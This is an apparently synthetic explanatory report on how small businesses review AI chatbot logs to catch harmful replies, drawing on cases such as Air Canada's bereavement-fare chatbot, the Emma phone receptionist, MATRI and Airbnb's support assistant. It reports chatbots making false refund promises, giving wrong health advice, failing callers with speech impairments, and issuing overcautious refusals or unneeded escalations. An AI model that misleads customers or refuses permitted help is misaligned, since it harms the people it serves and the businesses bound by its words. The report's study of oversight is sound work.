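# Conversation review by small businesses as oversight of their AI chatbots

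## What is conversation review by a small business, and what is it for?

Conversation review means reading the logs of finished conversations between customers and an AI chatbot to find harmful replies. A conversation log is the stored transcript of one exchange, with its time and any account details. A harmful reply is one that could injure, mislead or wrong a customer or someone else, or bind the business to something false. In a small business, the owner or an employee does the review. This non-specialist reviewer has other work to do and no training in AI safety, content moderation or law.

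No published study appears to measure how many harmful chatbot replies small businesses catch by reviewing conversations. Most of the relevant evidence is about other reviewers, such as paid annotators, content moderators and radiologists, and it applies only partly to a shop owner.

### Who can see what

A customer's question usually passes through three companies. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the AI model. A chatbot vendor builds a product on that model and sells it to businesses. The deployer is the business that offers the chatbot to its own customers. Some companies have two of these roles. Google, for example, sells both a model and a tool for building chatbots.

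Deployers need little technical skill. Business Matters' *How UK Small Businesses Can Introduce Conversational AI* (2026), a trade-magazine article that promotes one vendor, describes businesses creating an agent from a prompt or template and uploading their own documents. It suggests modest uses: handling appointment changes at a dental practice, taking job details from a tradesperson's customers out of hours, and answering "where is my order?" at an online shop. The deployer therefore supplies most of the facts and instructions behind the replies, though it plays no part in making the model.

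The customer sees one conversation and later learns the outcome, such as whether a refund arrived. The business can read all of its chatbot's conversations and check them against its prices, stock and orders, but it cannot see how the same model behaves for other businesses. A chatbot vendor may be able to compare conversations across many businesses if its contracts allow it. The model provider handles text from a far wider range of uses, but providers vary in how much of it they keep and check. Neither the vendor nor the provider normally has the business's order records.

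Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST. Each company in the chain has only part of the information. According to one paper they cite, developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor use and report what they learn. That is too strong for providers that run their own checks on traffic, but those checks can't establish whether a quoted price was right.

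Workshop participants also left open whose job monitoring is, but UK consumer law is clearer about liability. A business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A breach can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

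Small firms use AI less than large ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% of firms with four or fewer. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 49% for firms with 250 or more employees and 28% for those with up to nine in June 2026. Those figures cover all kinds of AI. Customer service chatbots are much rarer. Among businesses that handle digital data, the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 4% of those with up to nine employees reported using one, compared with 21% of those with 250 or more. Only 8% of the smaller firms that use AI had a formal written policy on it, so an owner who reads chatbot logs will often have no written standard to judge them by.

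### What a log holds and what it leaves out

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that the use of an AI system generates. This includes the model's input and output text, calls to outside tools (to look up an order, for example) and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The paper was written for researchers, and a shop's dashboard may show less. A phone agent's records can also include the caller's number, a recording, a summary, the caller's mood and whether the call needs a follow-up, according to Power's *Phone Agent call records, recordings, feedback, and deletion*.

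How much of a chatbot's conversations a business can read depends on settings that the owner may never have opened. Google Cloud's *Conversation history* describes a tool that can be switched on or off and logs at most 500 turns of any conversation. ElevenLabs keeps transcripts and recordings for two years by default, according to its *Retention* page, and the business can shorten or extend that period. Transcripts that a business downloads through Microsoft's Power Apps go back 30 days unless someone changes the period.

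Other gaps are harder to notice. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building chatbots, saves transcripts automatically but omits replies that draw on SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. If a business keeps its price list and returns policy there, the log will be missing the bot's answers about prices and returns, which are the ones the owner is best able to check. Phone records have a similar gap for people who never got through. According to Vonage, which sells phone agents, reports of calls that nobody picked up or that failed to start are usually blank.

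Even a complete log doesn't record what happens to the customer after the conversation ends. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report on bank chatbots by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, draws on evidence from 2022 and 2023. It quotes a customer whose virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles" on the day a card payment was due. The customer expected a late fee as a result, but a transcript of the conversation wouldn't show whether the bank charged one.

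A log doesn't contain the correct answer, so the person reading it has to supply one. Researchers call a trusted set of correct answers "ground truth". Rao and colleagues list its absence among the main barriers to checking systems in use, because such answers often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive.

A business's size also affects who can read its chatbot logs. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, masks direct identifiers in its support data and both audits and time-limits access to conversation logs. In a five-person shop, anyone with the dashboard password can probably read everything.

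### Reading afterwards, approving live and testing first

Before launch, the business, or someone it hires, tests the chatbot by asking it questions and trying to make it misbehave. In *Risk Management for AI Chatbots*, McCallum (2023) advised companies to run such tests during development and to read samples of real prompts and replies afterwards. Reading real conversations remains necessary even when testing goes well, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and customers ask things that no tester thought of.

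Under live approval, a person checks each of the bot's replies before the customer sees it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes several forms of close supervision in health care. In some systems, a physician must approve a prescription before the patient gets it. Alan Health, a health company, requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitors every response and contacts the patient if one is inappropriate. This is review rather than approval, because the patient already has the reply. A shop that bought a chatbot to answer enquiries at 9pm has nobody to staff any of these arrangements, but it can read some of the conversations later.

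The EU's AI Act also separates record-keeping from supervision for high-risk systems. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events, that Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them during use, and that keeping the log does not by itself satisfy Article 14. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A shop's order-tracking bot will seldom count as high-risk, but these criteria are a fair test of any reviewer, including an owner, who has the authority but usually lacks the training.

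By the time the owner reads a bad reply, the customer may have had it for weeks. The owner can still write to correct the mistake or honour what the chatbot promised, if the owner can identify the customer from the log. That works for a misquoted refund but comes too late if the customer has already acted on dangerous advice.

The owner can also change the bot's instructions or replace the out-of-date document behind the error. The CMA asks businesses to have someone "with appropriate experience" regularly read exchanges with customers, along with any complaints, and then to refine their prompts or workflows quickly. One of its examples is an agent that does not always take account of the shop's extended returns policy when deciding on refunds. Most of the value of review probably comes from fixes like these. A fault in the instructions or documents can recur whenever a customer asks the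 same question, so correcting it once prevents later errors, whereas a one-off mistake leaves nothing obvious to correct.

Some faults lie in the vendor's product or in the model, and the owner can only report them, though it is not obvious where. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran were unsure where to report bad model behaviour and who has to fix it. The owner can switch the bot off without anyone else's cooperation, but the business then loses its out-of-hours cover.

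### What a reader needs in order to recognise harm

Some harmful chatbot replies take more knowledge to spot than others, and for a small business this matters more than how severe the replies are.

Some harms can be recognized just by reading the conversation. If the bot abuses a customer or encourages someone to hurt themselves, any attentive adult can see that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the shop or its trade.

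Some harmful chatbot errors are visible only to someone who knows the business's own facts, such as its prices and refund policy. An outside reader may not notice a wrong price, or a promise of a refund after 60 days when the shop allows 30. The owner can spot these errors more easily than any outside reader, including the provider's safety staff. The CMA's customer service examples are mostly of this type: wrong information about a product's features, a refund for the wrong amount, and a missed time limit.

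Other errors can be recognized only with professional knowledge. Suppose a health-food shop's bot wrongly tells a customer that a herbal remedy is safe to take with blood thinners. The reply is polite and fluent, and nothing in the shop's records contradicts it. Most shop owners would miss the error, though a pharmacist would catch it. Legal errors can be even harder to notice, because the owner may have the same misunderstanding. If the shop's written returns policy gives customers less than the law does, a bot that repeats the policy accurately will look correct to the owner who wrote it.

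The last kind is visible only across several conversations. A bot might give shorter and less useful answers to customers who write in imperfect English, though each answer might seem acceptable on its own. Dubois and colleagues therefore separate signals in a single message or transcript from patterns across many transcripts. Rao and colleagues cite the extreme case, in which harm is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Misuse can also appear as a pattern across conversations. McCallum notes that a sudden run of similar prompts may mean that someone has found a weakness and told others. An owner who reads a few conversations when business is slow will rarely have enough of them in mind to notice such patterns.

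These boundaries depend on who reads the conversations. A pharmacist who owns a pharmacy can spot medical errors that another shopkeeper can't, and an employee who started last week may not know the returns policy.

### Counting what review catches

Take an invented shop whose chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a month. Two of them contain a harmful reply. The owner reads 100.

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that contain a harmful reply, here 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%. The other measures are easiest to define if someone reads the whole month's conversations, so suppose that a very patient employee does, and flags 21 of them as harmful:

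| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 1,978 | 1,979 |
| Total | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations shown to a reader that the reader flags, here 1 of 2, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the reader flags, here 20 of 1,998, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 1 of 21, or about 5%. All three measures also apply to a classifier, a program that scores text for listed kinds of harm.

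The employee wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but still raises 20 false alarms for each harmful conversation found, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Catching every harmful conversation would barely help, because only 2 in 22 flagged conversations would then be harmful, up from 1 in 21.

A business can estimate its precision by rechecking the replies it flagged, but not its recall, which also depends on the harmful replies the reader missed.

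Recall also doesn't account for conversations that nobody opened. The owner reads 100 of the month's 2,000 conversations, or 5%, and the other 1,900 stay unread. The share of harmful conversations that the owner catches is therefore the chance that a harmful conversation is among the 100, multiplied by the chance that the owner recognises it there.

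## How have harmful chatbot replies come to light in practice?

In most published failures detailed enough to reconstruct, a customer noticed the problem first, and the business heard about it from the customer or a watchdog. The clearest exception is a doctors' surgery in London whose receptionists had to read the transcripts to do their jobs.

The best-known case concerns a large airline, but the others concern GP (family doctor) surgeries in England, which are much more like small businesses. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patient watchdog, points out that every surgery is an independent business that makes its own decisions. One surgery it describes has eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients.

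### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The bot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to MobileSyrup, a technology news site. But the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*.

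Moffatt learned the real policy from Air Canada employees, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling on his claim, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The employees may not have known that the bot had told him something different. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* describes another two and a half months of attempts to get the money. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, and it admitted that the bot had used "misleading words". The airline had taken about three months to accept that its chatbot was wrong, and the evidence came from a customer who had saved it himself. A year later, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024).

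Anyone who read the log and knew the fare rules could have caught this on the first day. A reader who didn't know the rules could have looked them up, because the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. But the reply was polite and specific, with a deadline and an official link, so someone skimming for rudeness or obvious nonsense would have missed it.

### Callers whom an AI receptionist could not understand

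Several surgeries in South Yorkshire use Emma, an AI phone agent made by QuantumLoopAI. Emma answers at once, asks why the patient is calling, takes their name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next. Emma doesn't diagnose anyone, so the harm in these cases is mostly that patients can't get through to the surgery, with false medical advice a smaller part.

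The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman whose speech was fragmented after a stroke. The stroke had also affected her right side, so she could hold the phone with only one hand and needed the speakerphone, which the AI receptionist, Emma, asked her not to use. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that she was 71 and tried five times to book an appointment. She then registered with another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system. Neither article dates the calls, so the delay between the first failure and the surgery's response is unknown.

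The patient knew during the first call that something was wrong. A receptionist checking the call records might have noticed repeated calls from one number without a booking. A recording would have made the reason fairly clear, but a transcript alone might not have, because garbled text could come from a bad line, a strong accent or a stroke. The request to turn off the speakerphone would also look harmless in a transcript unless the patient had explained why she needed it.

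Corbeels cautions that the reporting on this case doesn't establish whether other patients had the same trouble. Other reporting shows that some did, although nobody has published how often. Healthwatch Rotherham, another local watchdog, found that Emma works poorly with regional accents and speech impediments. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, quotes a patient who hung up and didn't bother to book. Healthwatch Doncaster heard from someone who couldn't make Emma understand their answers in four calls.

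It also heard from a woman in serious pain who had already tried the surgery's app and been offered an appointment a week away. When she rang instead, Emma kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She explained her symptoms, was told to go to A&E, and hung up in tears. This counts as an answered call in the figures the surgery receives. Emma answers every call immediately, so the share of calls answered will look excellent whether or not callers get any help. Only someone who read or listened to the conversation could tell whether the caller had been helped.

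At another surgery, reading the conversations would have revealed only part of the problem. Patients who couldn't use Emma began arriving before the doors opened at eight. They took the same-day appointments while other patients were still on the phone answering Emma's questions. The callers complained of queue jumping, and aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The surgery then stopped same-day booking in person, which removed the only route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. At that point it called in Healthwatch Doncaster, and has since turned Emma off.

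The front-desk receptionists noticed this problem before anyone could have found it in a log. A patient who gives up on the phone and walks to the surgery leaves no further calls to review. Staff elsewhere told Healthwatch Doncaster that their phones went quiet while the front desk got busier. A manager who looked only at the phone system could easily think it was working well.

### Surgeries where staff read what the system produced

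In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Rory Cellan-Jones describes visiting the Gordon House surgery in west London, where he is a patient. The surgery received 350 to 400 calls a day, and from 8am its receptionists worked through the transcripts in the inbox of Emma, its AI. He watched one receptionist read the transcript of a call from a man in his late 70s, decide that the man needed to be seen fairly soon, and ring him to arrange it.

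The staff needed no training in AI to find faults, and they found them quickly because the faults disrupted their work. Emma had recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". When a patient asked for medication, Emma didn't ask which one, so a receptionist had to call back to find out. Those calls also gave staff the correct answer, which a shop owner reading old chatbot logs often doesn't have.

Before launch, the practice's staff had spoken to other surgeries that were happy with Emma, set up a trial phone number and gone through training. The faults appeared anyway, and because they were in the vendor's product, the receptionists could work around them but not fix them. The practice reconsidered because more and more patients refused to talk to Emma and learned how to force a transfer to a person. The phone queues returned, and the practice has given the vendor two months' notice.

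Gordon House is weak evidence about whether an owner would read logs voluntarily. The receptionists read each request because a patient was waiting for an appointment. When a shop's chatbot answers a question about returns, the customer leaves and nobody at the shop needs to open the conversation.

Healthwatch Doncaster says someone at the surgery has to read Emma's output, spot what has gone wrong, ask the vendor for changes and check that they worked. It concludes that the surgeries where Emma has gone well are the ones that gave a person this job, while those where patients were still struggling after six months did not.

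This is probably the closest published evidence on review by non-specialists in small organisations, and it is fairly weak. It comes from conversations with surgeries, suppliers and patients, and nobody counted the faults that the readers found or missed. A surgery that assigns someone to read transcripts is also likely to take more care over everything else, such as telling patients how to reach a person, which could account for much of the difference.

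The claim is still plausible, because many of the faults had easy fixes that the surgeries didn't know about. A surgery can choose how many times a caller must ask for a person before Emma transfers the call, and which phrases trigger an immediate transfer. It can list phone numbers that bypass Emma, which would have suited the stroke patient. It can also decide what happens to callers without a smartphone or internet, though most surgeries had never checked that setting. An employee who reads ten transcripts in which callers repeatedly ask for reception knows enough to change the number of requests required, without help from an AI specialist.

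The cost of review is harder to accept, because Healthwatch Doncaster estimates that the reading and follow-up is a full-time job. One practice manager said that the phone agent, Emma, already cost as much as a full-time employee, so adding a full-time reader would roughly double the bill. Most small businesses buy a phone agent because they can't spare or find the staff.

### Weekly review of a maternal-health chatbot

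Two larger organisations have described their review of conversations in some detail. One runs MATRI, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp in India. University researchers, a health-technology company, a public-health nonprofit and a hospital built the system, which went live in January 2026 (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *MATRI*).

Each week the reviewers start by filtering the conversations and removing duplicates. They separate messages with real content from greetings and acknowledgements, then note each message's topic and its form, such as a standalone question or a fragment of a longer exchange. In the safety check, they look for emergencies the chatbot may have missed and for over-escalation, where it sends someone to urgent care without good reason. They also check for technical problems such as calculation errors, slow replies and failures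 to use what the patient has already said. Finally, they write down recurring patterns, pick representative examples and recommend changes.

The reviewers had reason to look for both missed cases and unnecessary escalations. In tests built from 150 expert-written patient profiles in three languages, the safety system missed 31 of 270 cases that needed care and escalated 24 of 180 that didn't. Of the 31 missed cases, 27 needed care the same day and four were immediate emergencies. An untrained reader would also find the same-day cases harder to recognise. Most people would react to heavy bleeding in pregnancy, but they might not know that an unborn baby moving less than usual calls for seeing a doctor that day.

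In a separate check, maternal-health experts reviewed all 17 cases, out of 781 real questions, in which the system had sent a prewritten safety reply. They agreed with the reply in 15 cases and judged the other two to be overcautious refusals. This check can find false alarms but not missed emergencies, because a missed emergency never triggers the safety reply. The weekly review also covers ordinary replies, so it might find a missed emergency.

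The weekly routine was meant to find recurring faults and guide improvements. Jha and colleagues state that it did not estimate an overall accuracy or safety rate. The routine changed as new faults turned up, and no clinician confirmed the reviewers' risk labels. Removing duplicates also makes a rate harder to estimate. If 50 people ask the same question and get the same bad answer, a reviewer may see it only once, which is enough to fix the answer but not to show how many people received it. The paper doesn't report how many messages reviewers read or how many harmful replies they found.

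### Airbnb's review before a wider release

Airbnb's support assistant handles millions of conversations a month. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the company moved from a system in which one model did everything to one in which a large model decides what to do and a smaller model writes the reply. Before offering the new system to more customers, the company had 28 annotators review 1,173 of the system's conversations, producing 2,335 judgements, or about two per conversation. The shop owner in the earlier example, who reads 100 conversations a month, would need almost a year to read that many once.

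Airbnb held back the wider release of one development version after it failed an internal risk check, even though it had passed checks that its answers were correct and based on the company's own sources. Zhao and colleagues don't say which risk it failed on, but the failure suggests that accuracy checks alone are not enough. For example, a reply can describe a refund policy correctly and still promise the customer something that the company won't deliver.

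The company also used five classifiers, which it had calibrated against experts' labels, to measure how often replies carried certain risks. The figures below come from these classifiers rather than the 28 annotators. Airbnb ran the same customer requests through both systems but sent customers only the old system's replies. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of risk | Old system (2,795 turns) | New system (2,318 replies) |
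| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation or refund | 7.6% [6.7, 8.7] | 8.4% [7.3, 9.6] |
| General | 4.0% [3.3, 4.8] | 4.1% [3.3, 4.9] |
| False promise | 1.2% [0.8, 1.7] | 1.2% [0.8, 1.7] |
| Tax | 1.0% [0.7, 1.4] | 0.9% [0.6, 1.4] |
| Medical records | 0.0% [0.0, 0.2] | 0.1% [0.0, 0.3] |

None of the differences between the two systems is statistically significant, though Zhao and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the systems equally safe.

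The false-promise row is the most interesting for a small business, because Air Canada lost its case over a false promise. If the 1.2% rate carried over to a shop, an owner who read 100 replies would expect to find about one. That is doubtful, because Airbnb's mix of bookings, cancellations and disputes is unlike that of a shop whose bot mostly gives out opening hours. A flag also means only that a classifier detected a risky pattern, and people did not confirm each one as harmful. The rates count single replies, so they can't be compared directly with the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply.

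Deliberate testing found problems too. Six testers took 24 faults they had found in the new system and tried to reproduce them in the old one, which customers were already using. In 123 attempts, they reproduced every fault at least once.

Neither paper describes its reviewers' qualifications, but AI researchers and engineers designed both programmes and could change the software when a reviewer found a problem. Airbnb also has a team that reviews flagged conversations afterwards and contacts the customers. A shop owner has to do all these jobs alone, usually without access to the software.

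### What the public record leaves out

A chatbot failure becomes public when somebody notices it, minds enough to pursue it, and reaches a tribunal, a watchdog or a journalist. An owner who finds a misquoted refund in a log, writes to the customer and corrects the returns document has no reason to announce it and some reason to keep quiet. Cases like Air Canada's therefore don't show that customers catch harmful replies and reviewers don't. Airbnb's blocked release is known only because its engineers wrote a paper about the new system. RealHarm, a research collection of publicly reported chatbot failures, also omits those that businesses found and fixed without telling the public.

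Harm that nobody noticed is also missing. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake because it had promised him money and the airline refused to pay. Had the bot wrongly told him that no bereavement fare existed, he would probably have paid the full price and never found out. Customers are unlikely to discover errors that deny them something they didn't know they were owed. An owner who knows the policy could find either kind of error in the log equally easily, so review may be most valuable for the harmful replies that are least likely to produce a complaint.

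Healthwatch Doncaster notes that complaints figures also leave out the patients who changed surgery because of Emma. It asks surgeries to count the callers who gave up, but almost no surgeries do. It acknowledges that its own evidence overrepresents bad experiences, because people tend to contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. Still, many patients, especially younger ones, told it they preferred Emma to waiting in a phone queue.

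QuantumLoopAI says that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. Unless the company also asked callers who hung up, that figure may be accurate but leave out the people who matter most here.

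## How well do non-specialists spot a harmful reply?

An owner who opens a log containing a harmful reply may read the reply closely and still think it is fine, or may know enough to object but skim past it because the last 200 conversations were harmless. Researchers have studied both failures, though rarely together and apparently never with small-business owners reading their own logs. The evidence comes from survey participants, crowdworkers, students and radiologists.

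### Laypeople and experts on the same conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, came close to testing this question directly. They asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which a person tried to provoke an AI chatbot into saying something unsafe. A trust-and-safety expert, whose job is to apply a platform's content rules, also labelled every conversation. The researchers discarded 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label, a filter that a shop with only one reader doesn't have.

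In about 30% of the conversations, the expert saw something unsafe and the crowd did not. The reverse happened in about 4%. The crowd's recall, meaning the share of unsafe conversations it caught, depends on how many conversations the expert called unsafe. The researchers aimed for an even split between safe and unsafe, but some of the labels they used for this came from lay raters, so the expert's split may have been different. If the expert called half of the conversations unsafe, the crowd missed about 30 of every 50 unsafe ones, a recall of about 40%, and wrongly flagged about 4 of every 50 safe ones. If the expert called 60% unsafe, recall was about 50%.

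That is low for people who answered a list of safety questions about every conversation. But besides harm, the questions covered whether the chatbot had taken a political side or promoted a brand. A shop owner might see nothing wrong with either, so some of the crowd's misses were probably disagreements about the rules.

The comparison also assumes that the expert is right. One way to see how firm such a standard is is to measure how often readers agree with each other, and researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa. Kappa compares the agreement between two readers with the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags something:

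kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle risks to children, recruited 30 parents, some of them unfamiliar with AI. The parents marked replies as acceptable or unacceptable without a written policy, as most shop owners would have to. Agreement was 78%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.525, which *CAREBench* calls moderate. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on 53.7% of replies.

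For a shop, the raw percentage of agreement would be almost useless. Two employees who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree on 98% of all conversations, nearly always because neither had flagged the conversation, and their kappa would be zero.

Trained reviewers disagree too. In *MetaHarm* (2025), ten communication students trained for the task labelled harmful YouTube videos. They agreed on 87% of judgements about addictive content but only 59% of those about hate and harassment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared guide to score 360 AI replies about mental health. Interviews showed that they scored the same replies differently because they had different views about good care.

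Readers can disagree even about tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with three experts on empathic communication. In 48% of the conversations that the experts called dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. A conversation counted even if only one crowdworker disagreed with the experts, but a small shop may have only one person reading its chatbot's conversations, and that person could make the same judgment as that crowdworker.

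When non-specialists miss many of the replies that one expert labelled harmful for offence, bias or tone, it is partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Such disagreement doesn't explain missing a wrong price or dose.

### Errors that need professional knowledge

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, the UK or Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about common health problems. Ten contained accurate advice and five did not. After each one, participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate. These are their answers for the five inaccurate ones:

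| Complaint | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

On average, 58% of participants recognised the bad advice. Depending on the exchange, between 4% and 30% called accurate advice inaccurate. Chest pain is worryingly near the bottom of the table, but with only one wrong reply per complaint, the ordering may just reflect how blatant each error was. People who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the replies about as much as everyone else did, so an owner's confidence is probably a poor guide to whether they will spot a harmful reply.

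The 58% is more likely too high than too low for a real shop. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write deliberately wrong answers and judged for themselves, without a clinician, which ones were inaccurate. A third of the exchanges were wrong, and the survey asked about the accuracy of each one.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used a model's accidental errors. They took real patients' questions from a medical website, generated answers with the early language model GPT-3, and had four physicians rate the answers. Each of 96 laypeople read ten questions with answers, some from the AI and some from doctors, and said whether each answer was valid.

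Participants rejected only 13% of the AI answers that physicians had rated as low in accuracy, along with 5% of the good AI answers and 19% of the answers written by doctors. They may have rejected the doctors' answers more often partly because these were harder to follow. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, against 4.48 for the inaccurate AI answers.

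An owner reading logs knows that a machine wrote the replies, but that may not help much. In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, and the labels had little effect on most ratings. Physicians, however, rated AI answers lower when they knew the source.

The gap between 13% and 58% is large. "Valid" is a lower standard than "accurate", and the low-accuracy group included answers that physicians had mostly rated "maybe". Both would lower the 13%. Still, a shop's bot makes mistakes without being told to, as GPT-3 did. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be no easier for a layperson to spot.

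The evidence on legal advice is weaker. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The AI's text was more complex than the lawyers', so ease of reading can't explain the preference here. One possible reason is that lawyers hedge and present both sides. The experiment didn't test whether people noticed wrong advice, so it gives no recall figure.

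Reviewers are most likely to miss a wrong answer when they already believe the same mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used factual questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. When the AI answered without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. They also spent less time on the wrong answers. According to the paper, this result comes from choosing hard questions and shouldn't be generalised. But an owner who misunderstands the law on returns faces the same problem when the chatbot repeats the misunderstanding.

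### Where the owner knows better

Owners should be better than outsiders at spotting errors about their own business, such as an out-of-date delivery charge. No one has measured how much better, and the indirect evidence is modest. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge news articles written by humans or by AI. People who said they knew the subject judged more accurately, but the correlation was 0.35, which explains only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Judging news is also a different task from checking one's own prices.

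People often rely on poor quality as a cue, which won't help them spot an error such as a wrong delivery charge in an otherwise excellent reply. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked AI users how they had recognised made-up content, and more than half of those who had come across it mentioned poor quality. One participant's answer could apply to anyone who reads logs: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

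Checking replies against a record should work better than relying on memory. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people detected more AI fabrications when they could see web search results next to the answer, though the extra reading may have demanded more effort. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. A business owner can use the current price list and returns policy as sources, keeping them open beside the log. This matters most when someone else reviews the log, such as a weekend assistant who may not know that the delivery charge changed.

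Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee that a reader will point out what is wrong. *PRISM* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of research papers. It pooled the flaws raised in all the reviews and found that the human reviews contained 31% of the critical ones and 25% of the minor ones. Some reviewers may have noticed flaws and left them out, and a research paper is much longer than a chat about a refund. But the reviewers were specialists reading work in their own field, and they expected to find problems.

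### Reading when nearly everything is fine

In the experiments on chatbots, bad replies appeared in a third of Denecke and Gabarron's exchanges and probably in about half of the conversations that Aroyo and colleagues used. In the invented shop described earlier, only two conversations in 2,000 are harmful, so an owner who reads 100 a month would come across one about every ten months.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It seems to have two main causes. After many searches that turn up nothing, people give up sooner on each new one, and they also want stronger evidence before reporting a find. This is usually sensible, because most of the odd things people half-notice turn out to be nothing.

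Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The T appeared on half of the screens in one block and on a tenth of them in another. The average score, hits minus false alarms, was 56% when the T was common and 40% when it was rare. Students who spent longer on the screens without a T did better. In earlier experiments they review, untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that appeared on at most one screen in ten.

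Individual readers may differ more than these averages suggest. In one earlier experiment with 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A business with only one reader could therefore do much better or worse than the average.

Experts are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists who read breast scans at a large hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 scans with known results into the normal workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted scan. Six of them later read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

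In routine work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the session where half of the scans showed cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were caught by all six readers in the later session, and each of the other eight was caught by at least one reader, so the signs were visible. The false-positive rate was 20% in routine work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

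The two conditions differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was. One was a working clinic, and the other was an obvious experiment with no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real. Keeping both conditions in the clinic would have required adding so many cancers to the normal workload that the radiologists would have noticed.

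### What carries over from images to transcripts

Looking for a tumour and reading a transcript both involve deciding when to stop looking and how much evidence is enough. An owner who has read 300 harmless conversations will probably start to skim and to assume that ambiguous replies are harmless. Both habits would make the owner miss more harmful replies.

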